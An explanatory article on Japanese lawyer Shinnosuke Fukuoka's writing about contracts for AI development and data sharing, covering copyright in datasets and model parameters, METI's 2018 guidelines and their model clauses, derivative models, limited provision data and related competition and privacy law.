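# Shinnosuke Fukuoka on contracts for AI development and data sharing in Japan

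## Fukuoka's 2017 account of who controls a trained model

Contracts for AI development in Japan are usually between a user company, which orders an AI system and supplies the data it learns from, and a vendor company, which builds the system or runs it as an online service. Both contribute something of value to the result, and both may later want to reuse it, sell it to others or keep it from a competitor. Nobody can own data under the Civil Code because it is not a physical thing, as Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) explained in its Contract Guidelines on Utilization of AI and Data of June 2018 (the 2018 guidelines). Copyright, patent and trade secret law provide some protection, and the parties have to settle the rest by contract.

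Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a partner in the Tokyo office of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi, has written about contracts for AI development and data sharing since 2017 and sat on the committee behind METI's guidelines. He studied law at the University of Tokyo and at Duke, qualified in 1998 and joined the firm in 2001. According to the firm's profile page, *Shinnosuke FUKUOKA*, his technology practice covers AI, big data and the internet of things, and he also practises insolvency law, with past clients including Japan Airlines. He wrote *Law and Strategy of the Internet of Things and Artificial Intelligence* (2017, second edition 2019) with Hiroshi Kuwata and Megumi Ryoya. *Artificial Intelligence: Law and Issues* followed in 2018. With Hidetoshi Matsumura he wrote *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice* (2019) and *Data Contract Law* (second edition December 2021). The book list in his 2025 lecture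 on the terms of use of AI services, *利用規約を確認する観点と運用上の留意点*, also includes *The law relating to AI development and points for contract drafting* (2020) and *Legal Risks and Countermeasures for Generative AI* (2023). He and Gai Matsushita published an expanded edition of the 2023 book in December 2025.

### Six steps from data to model

In a four-page newsletter of December 2017, *AI の知財に関する法律上の諸論点* ("Legal issues in the intellectual property of AI"), Fukuoka divided a typical AI project into six steps and asked what rights arise during them. He named copyright, patents and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act as the main forms of protection but discussed only copyright.

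The project begins when the user gives the vendor raw data, which has been collected but not yet prepared for training. It may be customers' purchase records, a factory's operating data, or text and pictures from websites and social networks. Next the vendor writes the AI program, unless it already has one. It then selects and processes the raw data to make a training dataset that fits the program. Where the method requires it, people also label each record with the right answer, for instance by marking which photographs show a cracked part. Fukuoka stresses that labelling takes a lot of labour, and that choosing and processing data depend heavily on know-how that comes only from long trial and error.

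The vendor then trains the program on the dataset. The program repeatedly produces an answer, measures the error and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the trained parameters, which determine how the system responds to new inputs. The program and the trained parameters together form the trained model. In the fifth step, the vendor delivers this model to the user or offers it as a service. In the sixth step, the user or the vendor prepares a new dataset from additional data and trains the model further. The result is a derivative model, with new parameters and often the same program.

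By this time the contributions are hard to separate. The vendor's program calculated the numbers using the user's data, and a later round of training, perhaps by another company, changes them again. Fukuoka therefore considered each product of the project separately.

### Copyright in the dataset, the model and its successors

Japanese copyright law protects the creative expression of human thoughts or feelings. A bare fact expresses neither, so a temperature reading from a factory machine is not copyrighted, though a photograph or an article in the same raw data may well be.

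A training dataset can have its own copyright as a database work under Article 12-2 of the Copyright Act. The maker must have arranged the information systematically so that others can search it, and either the selection of the information or its systematic structure must be creative. Fukuoka writes that the creativity requirement is usually the problem. More general datasets are more convenient for training AI, but they tend to use a standard selection and structure, which a court may not consider creative. The most useful datasets are therefore at the greatest risk of having no copyright. Labelling may be the most expensive part of making a dataset, but neither work nor expense counts towards copyright under the test as Fukuoka states it.

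Fukuoka divides the trained model into a program and parameters. Copyright very probably covers the program if it is large or complex, because the Copyright Act expressly protects programs. This protection matters less if the vendor has used a general-purpose or open-source program, because competitors can use it too and the model's advantage over theirs lies in its parameters.

Yet the parameters had the least certain status. Fukuoka found no provision in the Act and no court decision on them. The argument against copyright is that a program generates the parameters automatically, so they express nobody's thoughts or feelings, or at least contain nothing creative. The argument in favour is that people designed the neural network, its structure reflects their ideas, and the parameters result from that structure and the training, so they include a human creative contribution. Fukuoka thought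 that a court might well deny copyright but that there was room for the opposite reading, and he did not choose between them.

Fukuoka argued that treating the code and parameters as a single program would not settle whether copyright protects a vendor against a rival who copies only the parameters. Copying part of a work infringes copyright only if that part is itself creative, so the answer would still depend on whether the parameters are creative.

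The argument from human design seems the weaker of the two. METI's 2018 guidelines distinguish the trained parameters from "hyperparameters", settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes, which people mainly choose. The training program then adjusts the parameters mechanically. People exercise judgement in choosing the network's structure and these settings, but a designer who could not have foreseen any of the resulting parameter values will find it hard to present them as personal expression.

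Whether parameters have copyright matters a good deal for a derivative model. Suppose a company trains a vendor's model further, changing the parameters but not the program. The vendor's copyright in the program carries over to the derivative model either way. If the parameters have no copyright, Fukuoka reasons, anyone may use and alter them, and the vendor that paid for the original training has no right in them. If they do have copyright, the company in principle needs permission, and the vendor may be able to claim the new parameters as a secondary work derived from the old ones.

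Even then, an exception in Article 47-3 lets the owner of a copy of a program reproduce and adapt it as far as necessary to use it on a computer. If parameters count as a program work, a user that took delivery of the model could perhaps rely on this exception to train it further for its own purposes. A user that reaches the model only through an online service could not, because it owns no copy.

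A user that supplied only facts, such as factory readings, gains little from any of this. It holds no copyright in the readings, and it neither wrote the program nor designed the network. Any claim it makes to the model or its successors needs another basis.

Because copyright in the parameters was so doubtful, Fukuoka concluded in the newsletter that the realistic measures for the time being were to settle the rights in the trained model by contract and to keep the model as a trade secret under the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. A contract works whether or not copyright exists, since the duty arises from the promise. As METI later put it, those who actually have access to unprotected data may use it freely unless a contract forbids them.

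A contract binds only the companies that signed it. Trade secret law can apply to outsiders, but only if the information is useful, not public and still managed as a secret. A vendor that delivers its parameters without a duty of confidentiality risks losing that protection. Further training is also a problem for contracts. *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, by another Japanese law firm, STORIA, warns that terms agreed for a trained model may not extend to a derivative model or to a "distilled" model, which developers train only on the first model's inputs and outputs. A clause that mentions only the delivered model may therefore leave the sixth step of Fukuoka's project unregulated.

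### Selling datasets after January 2019

The newsletter also dealt with other people's rights in the raw data. Anyone who copies a third party's pictures or articles into a dataset without permission infringes copyright in principle. Article 47-7 of the Copyright Act, as it stood in 2017, made an exception for information analysis by computer, which allowed a company to record works on a storage medium and adapt them to the extent necessary. Fukuoka pointed out that selling the copies to the public or uploading them to the web still infringed the copyright owner's rights. This seriously constrained any business that wanted to make training datasets containing other people's works and sell them to the public.

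STORIA's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning* interpreted the provision in much the same way. Under its reading, Article 47-7 covered a company that did all the work through to the finished model itself, but not one that prepared a training dataset for somebody else's model.

Article 30-4 replaced this rule on 1 January 2019. A side-by-side comparison by SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, shows that the old article permitted only recording and adaptation, while the new one permits use by any method, to the extent necessary, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in the work or to let others enjoy them. Watching a film for pleasure is enjoyment in this sense. The article gives information analysis as an example of a purpose other than enjoyment, and the legislature removed the word "statistical" from the definition of analysis, which makes it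 easier to include deep learning.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is in charge of copyright, addressed the sale of datasets almost directly in its guide to the reform, *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019). The agency explains that "enjoyment" refers to human beings, so an AI system that processes a work in training does not enjoy it. A company may therefore collect works as training data and supply that data to third parties, provided that those parties use it only to develop AI. The guide does not bind the courts, but it follows the wording of the article closely. In *The use of copyrighted works in data sets for machine learning*, Fukuoka (2019) expected the reform to increase the use of both Japanese and foreign works for machine learning in Japan, though he also saw uncertainties.

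Most of the obstacle he described in 2017 has thus gone. What remains depends partly on the buyer. A seller has to ensure that customers use the dataset only for AI development, most obviously through a clause in the sales contract. A proviso in Article 30-4 also excludes any use that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. STORIA thought the proviso would apply to a dataset that people could also enjoy as it stands, by viewing or listening to it.

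The Agency for Cultural Affairs gives a different example, in which one company sells a database arranged for easy analysis and another copies it for analysis. Article 30-4 does not cover this copying because it conflicts with the seller's market. A later official summary, *AIと著作権に関する考え方のポイント*, applies the same reasoning to data supplied online and to future as well as present markets for such databases.

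The Agency's example helps sellers of datasets less than it seems to, because it concerns a database *work*, one creative enough to have copyright. The general-purpose dataset that Fukuoka considered so hard to protect may not be creative enough, in which case its maker has no copyright of its own for the proviso to protect. The reform made it much easier to sell a dataset lawfully, but the seller still needs a contract to stop the first buyer from passing it on.

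### The status of parameters since 2017

METI's 2018 guidelines, published within six months of the newsletter, describe the parameters as a large quantity of numerical data without creativity, and as probably not, as a rule, subject to intellectual property rights. This supports the argument from automatic generation. However, the statement is hedged and appears in a guide to contracts, and a court need not follow it.

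The government's later papers could not settle the status of parameters for a court either. The Council for Cultural Affairs' *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), the main official paper on generative AI and copyright, says that it has no legal force and does not definitively assess existing generative AI. The AI 時代の知的財産権検討会's *中間とりまとめ* (2024), the interim report of a government study group on intellectual property in the AI era, opens with a similar warning.

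Courts had also decided few cases in the wider field. In a February 2024 lecture (*AIのガバナンス*), Fukuoka (2024) quoted a statement in the Council's draft that decisions directly concerning generative AI and copyright were still scarce. More than a year later, in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題*, Tamura (2025) knew of no reported Japanese case on whether AI output, such as a text or a picture, can be a copyright work.

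Outputs and parameters raise separate questions, but an older judgment that Tamura discusses in connection with outputs suggests how a court might reason about parameters too. In a 1984 dispute over long-tailed chickens, the Kochi District Court remarked that a bird with a beautiful long tail is not a copyright work, even if the breeder obtained it by careful crossing and special rearing. The remark was not necessary to the decision. The designer of a neural network is in a rather similar position to the breeder, because both use skill to arrange the conditions but do not control in detail the process that produces the result. If a court applied the same reasoning to parameters, the argument from human design would probably fail, and a vendor without a contract or trade secret to rely on would have little hope of stopping a rival from using its parameters.

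## The 2018 guidelines and contracts for developing AI

METI set up a committee on AI and data contracts in December 2017, the month of Fukuoka's newsletter, and published the guidelines in June 2018. Nishimura & Asahi's *Shinnosuke Fukuoka appointed as a Committee Member of the Ministry of Economy* announces his appointment. The last page of the guidelines' AI section also lists him as lead of the working group's AI team, which had six lawyers and a patent attorney. Gai Matsushita, later his co-author, and Taichi Kakinuma of the law firm STORIA were also members. The team and the ministry wrote the text together, so its positions are not necessarily Fukuoka's own.

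On 15 October 2018 Fukuoka explained the guidelines at a three-hour seminar. According to the seminar outline, the particular nature of AI technology means that companies cannot draft AI development contracts from the same viewpoint as contracts for conventional systems. The programme covered the technology, copyright, liability and the model contracts, and ended with cases from finance and insurance. Seibunsha published Fukuoka's book on AI development contracts in 2020.

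The AI section has no legal force, and companies remain free to agree on something else.

### Why a vendor cannot promise performance on unseen data

Conventional software follows rules that programmers write. If the parties settle the requirements properly at the start, the vendor can usually predict what the program will do and trace a fault afterwards. Machine learning instead infers a rule from a limited set of examples.

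METI's committee sees three limits in trained models. A model may fail on inputs whose statistical distribution is very different from that of the training dataset. It may also miss rare events that the dataset hardly reflects. Finally, some error always remains on new inputs because nobody can remove all statistical bias from a dataset.

In one of the committee's examples, a vendor trains a model to find scratches on a machine maker's products, using pictures taken under ideal conditions. Visual noise in the real factory may make the model less accurate there than in earlier tests, so the parties need to test it on site before the maker relies on it.

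When signing the contract, the vendor often cannot tell whether the user's data will produce a useful model. If the model performs poorly, engineers may be unable to say whether the cause is the data, the training settings or a bug.

According to the committee, a vendor's guarantee can be reasonable for known inputs if the parties fix the test data and conditions. The committee concedes in a footnote that conventional software can also behave unpredictably on new inputs, so AI differs from it in degree. It also warns companies not to let "AI" become a magic word in negotiations. Technical uncertainty is a reason to discuss who bears the risk, but the parties can still tie payment to results, adjust the price or decide not to sign.

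### The four stages of a project

The committee recommends dividing a project into four stages, normally with a separate contract for each. Under the older "waterfall" method, the parties fix the requirements at the beginning and build towards them. In "agile" projects, developers build software in short cycles, often under one framework contract. Under the committee's "exploratory" method, the parties don't settle the final product or a contract for the whole project in advance.

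| Stage | Purpose | Contract | What the vendor delivers | Where the parties can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | See from a small data sample whether a model is feasible | Confidentiality agreement | Usually a short report | Before a PoC contract |
| PoC | Test whether the data can give the accuracy the user wants | PoC contract | A report, sometimes a pilot model | Before a development contract |
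| Development | Train the model | Software development contract | The trained model, sometimes also the training dataset | Before ordering more training |
| Additional training | Train the delivered model on new data | Maintenance, training support or new development contract | A derivative model | As that contract provides |

The model agreement for the assessment stage assumes a short, free trial. The main task at this stage is to define the problem, which is the user's responsibility, with the vendor's help. The committee observes that companies often order a model with no clearer aim than to introduce AI. Deciding what the model should achieve, how to measure success and which data are necessary can take months, in which case the parties may agree on a fee.

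At the proof-of-concept (PoC) stage, the vendor trains and improves a trial model. Under the model contract, the vendor keeps the copyright in its report, and the user may use the report only to consider the results. If the vendor also supplies a pilot model, the parties need terms on rights similar to those in a development contract. An optional clause obliges both sides to make every effort to reach a development contract if the PoC promises a substantial benefit. A user who wants to be free to stop after the PoC should probably leave this clause out.

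Development may not go as planned, so Article 10 of the model development contract lets either party request changes to the scope, schedule or price. The other party must negotiate promptly and in good faith but need not agree. The committee offers no model contract for additional training because the clauses on rights and liability would be almost the same as those in the development contract. Another vendor may do the additional training, which makes the rights in the first model especially important.

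The separate contracts limit the loss from a failed project, because a user whose PoC gives poor results has paid for the PoC but not for the full system. The two sides also have several chances to resolve differences in what they expect the model to do.

### Who answers for performance

Under a contract for work, the vendor owes a finished result and is liable for defects, whereas under a quasi-mandate it owes careful performance of a task. Conventional software projects commonly use a quasi-mandate while the parties work out the requirements, and a contract for work once they know what the vendor has to build. The guidelines' drafters consider a quasi-mandate more suitable at all four stages of an AI project, since even at the development stage the parties can rarely fix the specification and acceptance criteria in advance.

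The model development contract carries this through in several clauses:

- **Completion and warranty (Article 7).** The vendor has no duty to complete the model and does not guarantee that it will solve the user's business problem or achieve any particular result.
- **Acceptance (Article 11).** The user confirms that it has received the model. If it raises no specific written objection within the agreed period, the confirmation takes effect automatically.
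- **The user's data (Article 12).** The vendor need not check the data for accuracy and is not responsible for delays or defects that result from errors in it.
- **Use of the model (Article 20).** The user bears the risk of using the model, unless the contract provides otherwise or the vendor is at fault.
- **Damages (Article 22).** Either party can claim only for direct, actual and ordinary loss, and only within an agreed number of months. The vendor's liability stops at the amount of its fee. This cap does not apply to intentional harm or gross negligence.

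These terms favour the vendor, but Article 7 requires it to work with the care of a good manager, based on the general professional knowledge of its industry. The Japan Patent Office's model contract for joint AI research and development, *共同研究開発契約書（AI）*, explains that a vendor may well have breached this duty if it fails to produce a model that should have been easy to develop by industry standards. The vendor is then in effect responsible for the missing model, although it never promised to complete one. METI's committee also expects vendors to explain the uncertainties of machine learning carefully to their customers. A vendor that tested a model on the same records it had used for training, and reported the result as a forecast for new data, would probably fall short of professional care.

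The method of payment can bring a quasi-mandate close to a contract for work. The parties may agree on payment for time spent or for a defined result. If they choose payment by result and the vendor does not achieve the result, the vendor loses the fee. However, it is still not obliged to deliver a finished model, and it pays no damages unless it was careless or broke another term.

The Civil Code reform of April 2020 especially changed the rules for contracts for work. It replaced the old warranty against defects with liability for non-conformity, meaning work that does not match what the parties agreed. The 2018 guidelines had already noted that this liability would apply both before and after completion. Under the reformed Code, the user can demand repair and, if the vendor does not provide it, a lower price. The user must give notice within a year of discovering the problem, whereas the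 old one-year period generally ran from delivery. The later start helps buyers of AI, since a model's weaknesses may appear only when conditions change.

The reform also added payment by result to the Code's rules on mandate, in Article 648-2, but the duty is still to perform with care, not to succeed. The 2018 model contract still refers to the old defect warranty, so companies that reuse it should update the wording. The contract's cap on damages covers claims on any legal ground, so it should still apply after the reform.

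### Terms of use before ownership

Negotiations over rights often stall because both sides want to own the model. The user has paid for it and supplied valuable data, and fears that a competitor will benefit. The vendor has done the technical work and fears being unable to build similar models for anyone else. Some companies demand all the rights simply to be safe.

METI's committee advises vendors and users to pay more attention to terms of use. Some products of a project, such as trained parameters and much know-how, probably have no intellectual property rights to assign, so the contract has to regulate their use directly. Terms of use can also address each side's actual concern. For example, the vendor could own the model but agree not to supply it to the user's competitors for a fixed period, or the user could own it and let the vendor use it as far as the vendor's business requires.

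The parties can agree on who uses the model, for what purpose and for how long, whether they may modify it or pass it on, and how they share any profits. The committee suggests weighing each side's contribution, including its data, know-how, technical skill and costs, along with the price paid. A dominant customer that takes over a vendor's rights, or forbids their reuse, without negotiating proper payment may violate the Antimonopoly Act.

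Article 16 of the model development contract offers three choices for copyright: the vendor keeps it, the user acquires it on full payment, or the two hold equal shares once full payment is made. Co-owners may each use the work themselves without asking or paying the other. Each side keeps any rights it already held.

Article 17 gives patents and other intellectual property rights, except copyright, to the party whose people created the invention. If both parties contributed, they share the right in proportion to their contributions. Each may then use the invention but needs the other's consent to license it.

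Article 18 sets the terms of use, including for products that nobody owns. The fullest version of the article has a schedule stating what each party may do with each item. In one example, the vendor owns the rights in the dataset and the model. The user may run the model internally and train it further, but may not give the model or its successors to others. The vendor may sell them elsewhere, except to companies in the user's line of business during an agreed period.

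Under the shorter versions of Article 18, if the vendor owns the copyright, the user may use only the agreed deliverables, for its own business. If the user owns the copyright, the vendor may use the project's products, including know-how, only to carry out that project. A vendor that accepts this wording could be unable to reuse what it has learned, which the committee hopes to avoid.

Outputs follow the same general rule as other data, so the parties should agree on who may keep them and whether the vendor may use them for training. The committee considers the user largely responsible for acting on an output, because the user normally decides whether to follow it and often controls the quality of the input. The committee provides no model contract for AI services because the services vary so much and the AI-specific clauses would be basically the same as in development contracts.

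### A camera for care homes

The Patent Office's model contract illustrates these choices with a fictional project. A startup has an AI model that estimates people's posture from video, and a manufacturer of rehabilitation equipment wants to use it in cameras that monitor care-home residents. Their proof of concept suggests they can adapt a model the startup built for the safety of small children.

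In the finished system, video passes from the care home through the manufacturer to the startup's server, where the adapted model estimates the probability that a resident has had an accident or is wandering. The server returns the result through an API (an interface between programs), and the manufacturer's system displays a warning without the manufacturer ever receiving the model's code.

Both companies have good reasons to want control. The startup wants to work with many partners, and gaps in its ownership could count against it in a stock market listing or a sale of the company. The manufacturer points out that the adapted model depends on its data and its knowledge of accidents in care homes. It therefore wants exclusive use or some other economic benefit, and is willing to give up ownership in return.

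The startup and the manufacturer agree that the startup keeps its original posture model and the copyright in the adapted one. The manufacturer gets the copyright in the software that connects the two companies' systems, and in its documentation, because it may need to maintain them. Patents go to the company that made the invention. The parties leave the terms of use to a later service contract, in which they must take full account of the manufacturer's data and knowledge.

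So far, the manufacturer has secured a promise of consideration but not exclusive use. It would be in a stronger position if it settled the main terms of the service contract before signing away the copyright.

The performance clauses resemble METI's. The startup must work carefully but does not have to complete the model or reach a certain accuracy. It remains liable for faults caused solely by the connecting software. The manufacturer pays one instalment at the start and another after confirming that the system delivers outputs, whether or not they are accurate.

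The table uses invented figures to show who bears a shortfall in performance. In this example, the manufacturer hopes to detect 95 of every 100 falls, the startup has worked carefully, and the connecting software works properly.

| Terms | The model detects 91 falls in 100 on agreed test recordings | It detects 96 on the test recordings but only 85 in care homes |
|---|---|---|
| Patent Office model contract | The manufacturer pays in full and bears the shortfall | The manufacturer pays in full and bears the shortfall |
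| Second instalment due only at 95 on the test recordings | The startup loses the second instalment | The manufacturer pays in full and bears the shortfall |
| Contract for work promising 95 on the test recordings | The startup must improve the model or accept a lower price | The manufacturer pays in full and bears the shortfall |

The choice of test therefore matters as much as the choice between a quasi-mandate and a contract for work. The Patent Office suggests setting aside part of the manufacturer's data and testing the finished model on it. But such data usually share the biases of the training data, so a model that scores well on them may not do as well in a new care home. If the manufacturer wants protection against the result in the last column, the startup has to promise a level of performance in actual use, and will probably charge more for that promise.

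### Derivative and distilled models

Kakinuma's objection is the same as STORIA's warning that terms for a trained model may not cover models derived or distilled from it. For example, a user that has agreed not to pass on a vendor's model could train it further and pass on the result, arguing that the new parameters are something different.

The guidelines' drafters, Kakinuma among them, largely accept the objection. They write that a ban on using a model does not automatically forbid creating or using new parameters through further training or distillation. They also doubt that copyright would help, because even if the original parameters were protected, the new training would in many cases prevent a finding of infringement. This view is less favourable to vendors than Fukuoka's newsletter, which left room for a claim to the new parameters as a secondary work.

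Contracts also need separate clauses on the reuse of parameters and the use of successor models. A confidentiality agreement that forbids a vendor to use the customer's pictures for other purposes may still leave the vendor free to reuse the parameters it obtained from them, because the parameters are separate data. Owning the first model does not entitle a company to use a successor that the other side has trained.

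The drafters respond with Article 19 of the model development contract, which has optional items forbidding the creation of derivative and distilled models. The contract defines a derivative model broadly, as any new trained model made using the original. A catch-all item covers similar acts, but the drafters advise companies to name the forbidden acts as precisely as they can.

These items mostly answer the objection as far as drafting is concerned, but proof remains difficult because further training takes place inside the other company and the new model may show no recognisable trace of the old one. In the care-home project, API access keeps the code secret, but the manufacturer still sees both the videos and the results, which is what it would need for distillation.

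The committee therefore suggests restricting conduct that outsiders can observe. For example, a contract could bar a party from selling a competing service in a certain field for a certain time. Such a clause is easier to enforce than a ban on hidden training, but it also restricts honest competition and must comply with the Antimonopoly Act.

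## Contracts for sharing data since 2019

A company often has no property right in its data to sell, but it can offer another company access and ask for promises about how the data will be used. In January 2019 Fukuoka explained the legal background in a newsletter, *日本におけるデータ法の体系* ("The system of data law in Japan"). Japan has no single data statute, only a patchwork of laws with different purposes. As in METI's guidelines, the starting point is that anyone with access to data may use it freely unless a law or contract provides otherwise. Control therefore usually lies with whoever runs the server or issues the passwords.

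### Nine classes of data

Fukuoka divides data into nine classes, most of which can overlap. A customer list, for instance, may be both a trade secret and personal data. The table groups the classes by what the law does for the holder.

| Effect for the holder | Classes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| No claim against other users | General data, such as temperatures or traffic counts | The holder can only refuse access |
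| A claim against the other party | Data under a contract | The contract does not in general bind outsiders |
| Claims that can reach outsiders | Data protected by the Unfair Competition Prevention Act, by intellectual property law or by tort law | Each law has its own conditions, and bare data often lack the creativity that copyright requires |
| Criminal penalties for intruders | Data protected by the Penal Code and the law against unauthorised computer access | Only some forms of access are crimes |
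| Restrictions on the holder | Personal data, data subject to competition law, and data under other laws, such as doctors' and banks' duties of confidentiality | The holder may be unable to use or share the data freely |

A contract is the most flexible of these tools because the parties can choose almost any terms, although the Civil Code voids some unfair standard terms. Protection against outsiders is again weak. A supplier can sue a subscriber that passes a dataset to a third party, but needs another legal basis to sue the third party.

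### Trade secrets and data for many customers

The Unfair Competition Prevention Act sometimes provides that basis. A supplier can share a trade secret under a confidentiality agreement without losing the Act's protection. However, a supplier with hundreds of subscribers will find it hard to argue that the data are still secret, and Fukuoka warns that the protection may fail.

The legislature therefore created a second category, limited provision data, with effect from 1 July 2019. METI's *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン 1.1版* (2019), the updated version of the 2018 guidelines, explains the conditions:

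- **Specific recipients.** The supplier provides the data to particular customers or members as a business. Data that anyone can have for free do not qualify.
- **Considerable quantity.** The supplier has accumulated enough data electronically for the collection itself to have value. The price and the work of collecting the data count here, although work does not count towards copyright.
- **Access control.** The supplier uses a technique such as user authentication. Preventing copying is not enough.
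- **Technical or business information.** This covers most useful data, but not illegal or seriously harmful content.
- **No overlap with secrets.** In 2019 the Act excluded all data managed as secret. Since April 2024 it has excluded only trade secrets. A password that merely ensures customers pay does not make the data secret.

The Act forbids obtaining such data by theft, fraud or other improper means. A customer that properly received the data violates the Act if it breaches its duties by using or disclosing them for improper profit or to harm the supplier. An outsider that knew of the wrongdoing when it acquired the data may not use or disclose them. One that finds out later may keep using the data and may pass them on within the terms of its purchase. The supplier can seek an injunction and damages, but the Act has no criminal penalties for these acts.

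A leaked dataset can therefore remain in use at an innocent buyer's company, so preventing a leak matters more than suing afterwards. METI suggests that the contract name the staff who may see the data, require separate storage and allow inspections. The parties can also fix the damages for a leak in advance, but if they set the sum too low, a recipient may profit by breaking the contract and paying. Another option is to put the recipient's analysis server inside the supplier's factory, so that most of the data never leave the building.

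### Copied databases in court

Fukuoka mentions two court decisions on copying without naming them. They are almost certainly the ones METI discusses. In the Tsubasa System case, the Tokyo District Court held in an interim judgment of 25 May 2001 that wholesale copying of a database could be a tort, even if copyright did not protect the database, if its maker had invested labour and money in it.

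The Supreme Court took a narrower view on 8 December 2011, in a case about North Korean films. It held that using a work that the Copyright Act does not protect is not a tort unless special circumstances exist, such as harm to a legally protected interest other than the interest in exploiting the work. Fukuoka treats the ruling's effect on uncopyrighted databases as disputed. METI expects tort claims over them to succeed only in exceptional cases. Even a successful claim normally leads to damages rather than an injunction, so the copier may be able to continue.

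### Cartels, strong buyers and data monopolies

Competition law restricts what companies may agree about data. Fukuoka identifies three risks under the Antimonopoly Act. Competitors that exchange price data may form a cartel. A company in a superior bargaining position may abuse it by unfairly extracting data from a trading partner. Large platforms had also raised the question, still unsettled in 2019, of whether keeping data to oneself can be an unlawful monopoly.

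METI, relying on a Fair Trade Commission study group, considers the collection and use of data generally good for competition. A shared data pool becomes risky if its members can work out the content, price or quantity of each other's future products. METI's example of unfair extraction is a manufacturer that uses its bargaining power to force a small mould maker to hand over drawings and other data from its work. The manufacturer is safer if it negotiates proper payment, as with a vendor's rights in a model.

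### Three kinds of data contract

The guidelines' data section covers three types of contract. A data provision contract covers data that one party undisputedly has already. For example, a manufacturer might license its test results to a company that wants to develop a similar product faster. A data creation contract covers new data that several parties help to produce, such as the operating records of one company's machine in another's factory. In a data sharing contract, companies contribute data to a platform, which stores, combines or analyses them for its members.

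METI supplies model contracts for the first two situations. Platforms differ too much in purpose and membership for a model, so it lists points for their terms of use instead. The main clauses deal with similar problems in all three:

| Clause | Data provision | Data creation | Data sharing on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | What the recipient may do with the data | What each party may do, and with which data at what level of detail | What members may do under the terms of use |
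| Derived data | Whether the recipient may use the results of its processing | Who may analyse the data and use the results | Who has rights in results made from the pool |
| Onward transfer | Whether the recipient may pass the data on | Whether a party may license the data to outsiders | Who may join and receive data |
| Quality | Who is responsible if the data fall short of expectations | Whether anyone guarantees the content and a continuing supply | What contributors guarantee |
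| Liability | Who bears losses caused by using the data | How the parties divide costs and losses | Limits for the operator, contributors and users |
| End of the contract | Deletion and loss of access under a licence | What each party may keep | What happens to data and results when a member leaves or the platform closes |

**Data provision.** The parties should first decide whether they mean a transfer or a licence. METI uses "transfer" for the uncommon case where the supplier gives up all use of the data and deletes its own copy. Because nobody can own data, the two are easily confused. METI therefore advises a licensor to state that the recipient gets no rights beyond those expressly listed.

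Principles by the American Law Institute and the European Law Institute show what could happen without such a clause. Under the default terms for data transfers in the 2021 draft, which Morishita (2022) translated into Japanese in *ALI-ELIのデータ・エコノミーのための原則について⑴*, the recipient may use the data for any lawful purpose and pass them on to others, as long as it respects third parties' rights. The principles are not Japanese law, but the rule of free use that Fukuoka describes also favours the recipient when the contract does not address how the data may be used.

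Derived data need their own clause, just as parameters do in a development contract. METI defines derived data as new data produced by processing, analysing, editing or combining the original data, and considers its discussion of them relevant to training datasets and trained parameters too.

In data creation contracts, companies often argue about "data ownership". METI explains that the phrase usually means either actual control over access or a contractual claim to use the data. It offers no general test for who should have that claim, but says the parties should weigh their contributions, who owns the equipment, how closely the data relate to each business and any need for secrecy. METI considers it usually desirable to let the party best able to use the data do so, and for the parties to share the profits.

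The American and European principles go further by giving a party that helped to create data some rights without a contract. A factory could, for instance, demand access to machine data that it needs for maintenance or resale, but it could claim a share of the profits only in exceptional cases. Japanese law, as Fukuoka and METI describe it, contains no such general right, so a factory that may change machine suppliers should secure access to its operating history before it signs a contract.

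A member's departure is probably the most awkward matter for a data-sharing platform. Under the principles' default rule, a departing member gets its own data back, but data derived from them stay in the pool unless they are essentially identical to the original. The member can also take a copy of pool data that derive wholly or substantially from its contribution. A platform that trains models should settle this before training begins, because it may not be feasible to remove one member's influence from a finished model.

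Setting a price is also difficult because the parties may not know what the data are worth. METI suggests a small trial. A convenience store chain could use the data to rearrange the shelves in a few shops, measure the extra sales and pay accordingly before extending the method to all shops. Alternatively, the recipient could pay a fixed sum at first and a percentage of its profits later.

METI published version 1.1 in December 2019. It revised the data section, mainly to account for limited provision data and METI's January 2019 guidance on its protection. The revision kept the three contract types.

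### Fukuoka's books with Matsumura

Fukuoka's newsletter refers readers for more detail to *データの法律と契約*, the first edition of the book his firm calls *Data Contract Law* in English. Shojihomu published the 440-page book in January 2019. According to the newsletter, it covers the theory of data and the relevant laws, contract drafting and business strategy, and explains how to structure data purchases and platforms. It also contains model contracts and model terms of use, and discusses the 2018 amendments to the copyright and unfair competition laws.

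The first edition came out before limited provision data had any legal protection and before version 1.1. The second edition, published in December 2021, could take account of both, but the firm's notice of it does not describe the changes. The firm's notice of Fukuoka and Matsumura's other book, *Data Transaction Contracts and Practice*, likewise lists only the authors and the publisher, which is again Shojihomu.

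### METI's work on data linkage

METI has since turned to arrangements among several companies. It published *Commentary and Discussion Points on Model Agreements for Data Integration*, to which Gai Matsushita contributed. The firm's notice does not mention Fukuoka as a contributor.

In March 2026 JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation for the digital economy, reported to METI on a twelve-member study group. Its report, *データ連携コミュニティとそのガバナンスに関する調査及び検討会運営*, records the members' opinions rather than model clauses. Members thought most data sharing still happens between two companies, often a customer and its supplier. Rivals in the same industry find it harder to cooperate because each fears its data will increase a competitor's profits. They may all gain if everyone contributes, but a company that contributes alone wastes its effort.

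Members also found no settled answer to who is responsible when shared data cause a problem. In AI, the problem could be poor or deliberately corrupted training data from another company. Some suggested making one named party responsible for managing risk. Others proposed a central operator with standard terms and regular audits, or an association that companies have to join. They also advised starting with a small project and a clear purpose, which would make it easier to draft the purpose clause and decide what happens when the project ends.

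JIPDEC also reports that client companies have usually had a stronger position on rights than AI vendors, and that vendors have had to keep each client's data apart. Members expected combining data from several clients to become easier for vendors, partly because of a planned change to the personal information law, and called for work on reasonable contracts for this.

### The 2026 personal information law

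The Diet passed that change on 10 July 2026, and the government promulgated it on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026 (Watanabe 2026, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*). It had not taken effect by early December 2026. Some parts start on 17 January 2027 and the rest within two years of promulgation. Until the new rules start, a company generally needs people's consent to give their personal data to another company or to collect sensitive information about them, such as medical histories.

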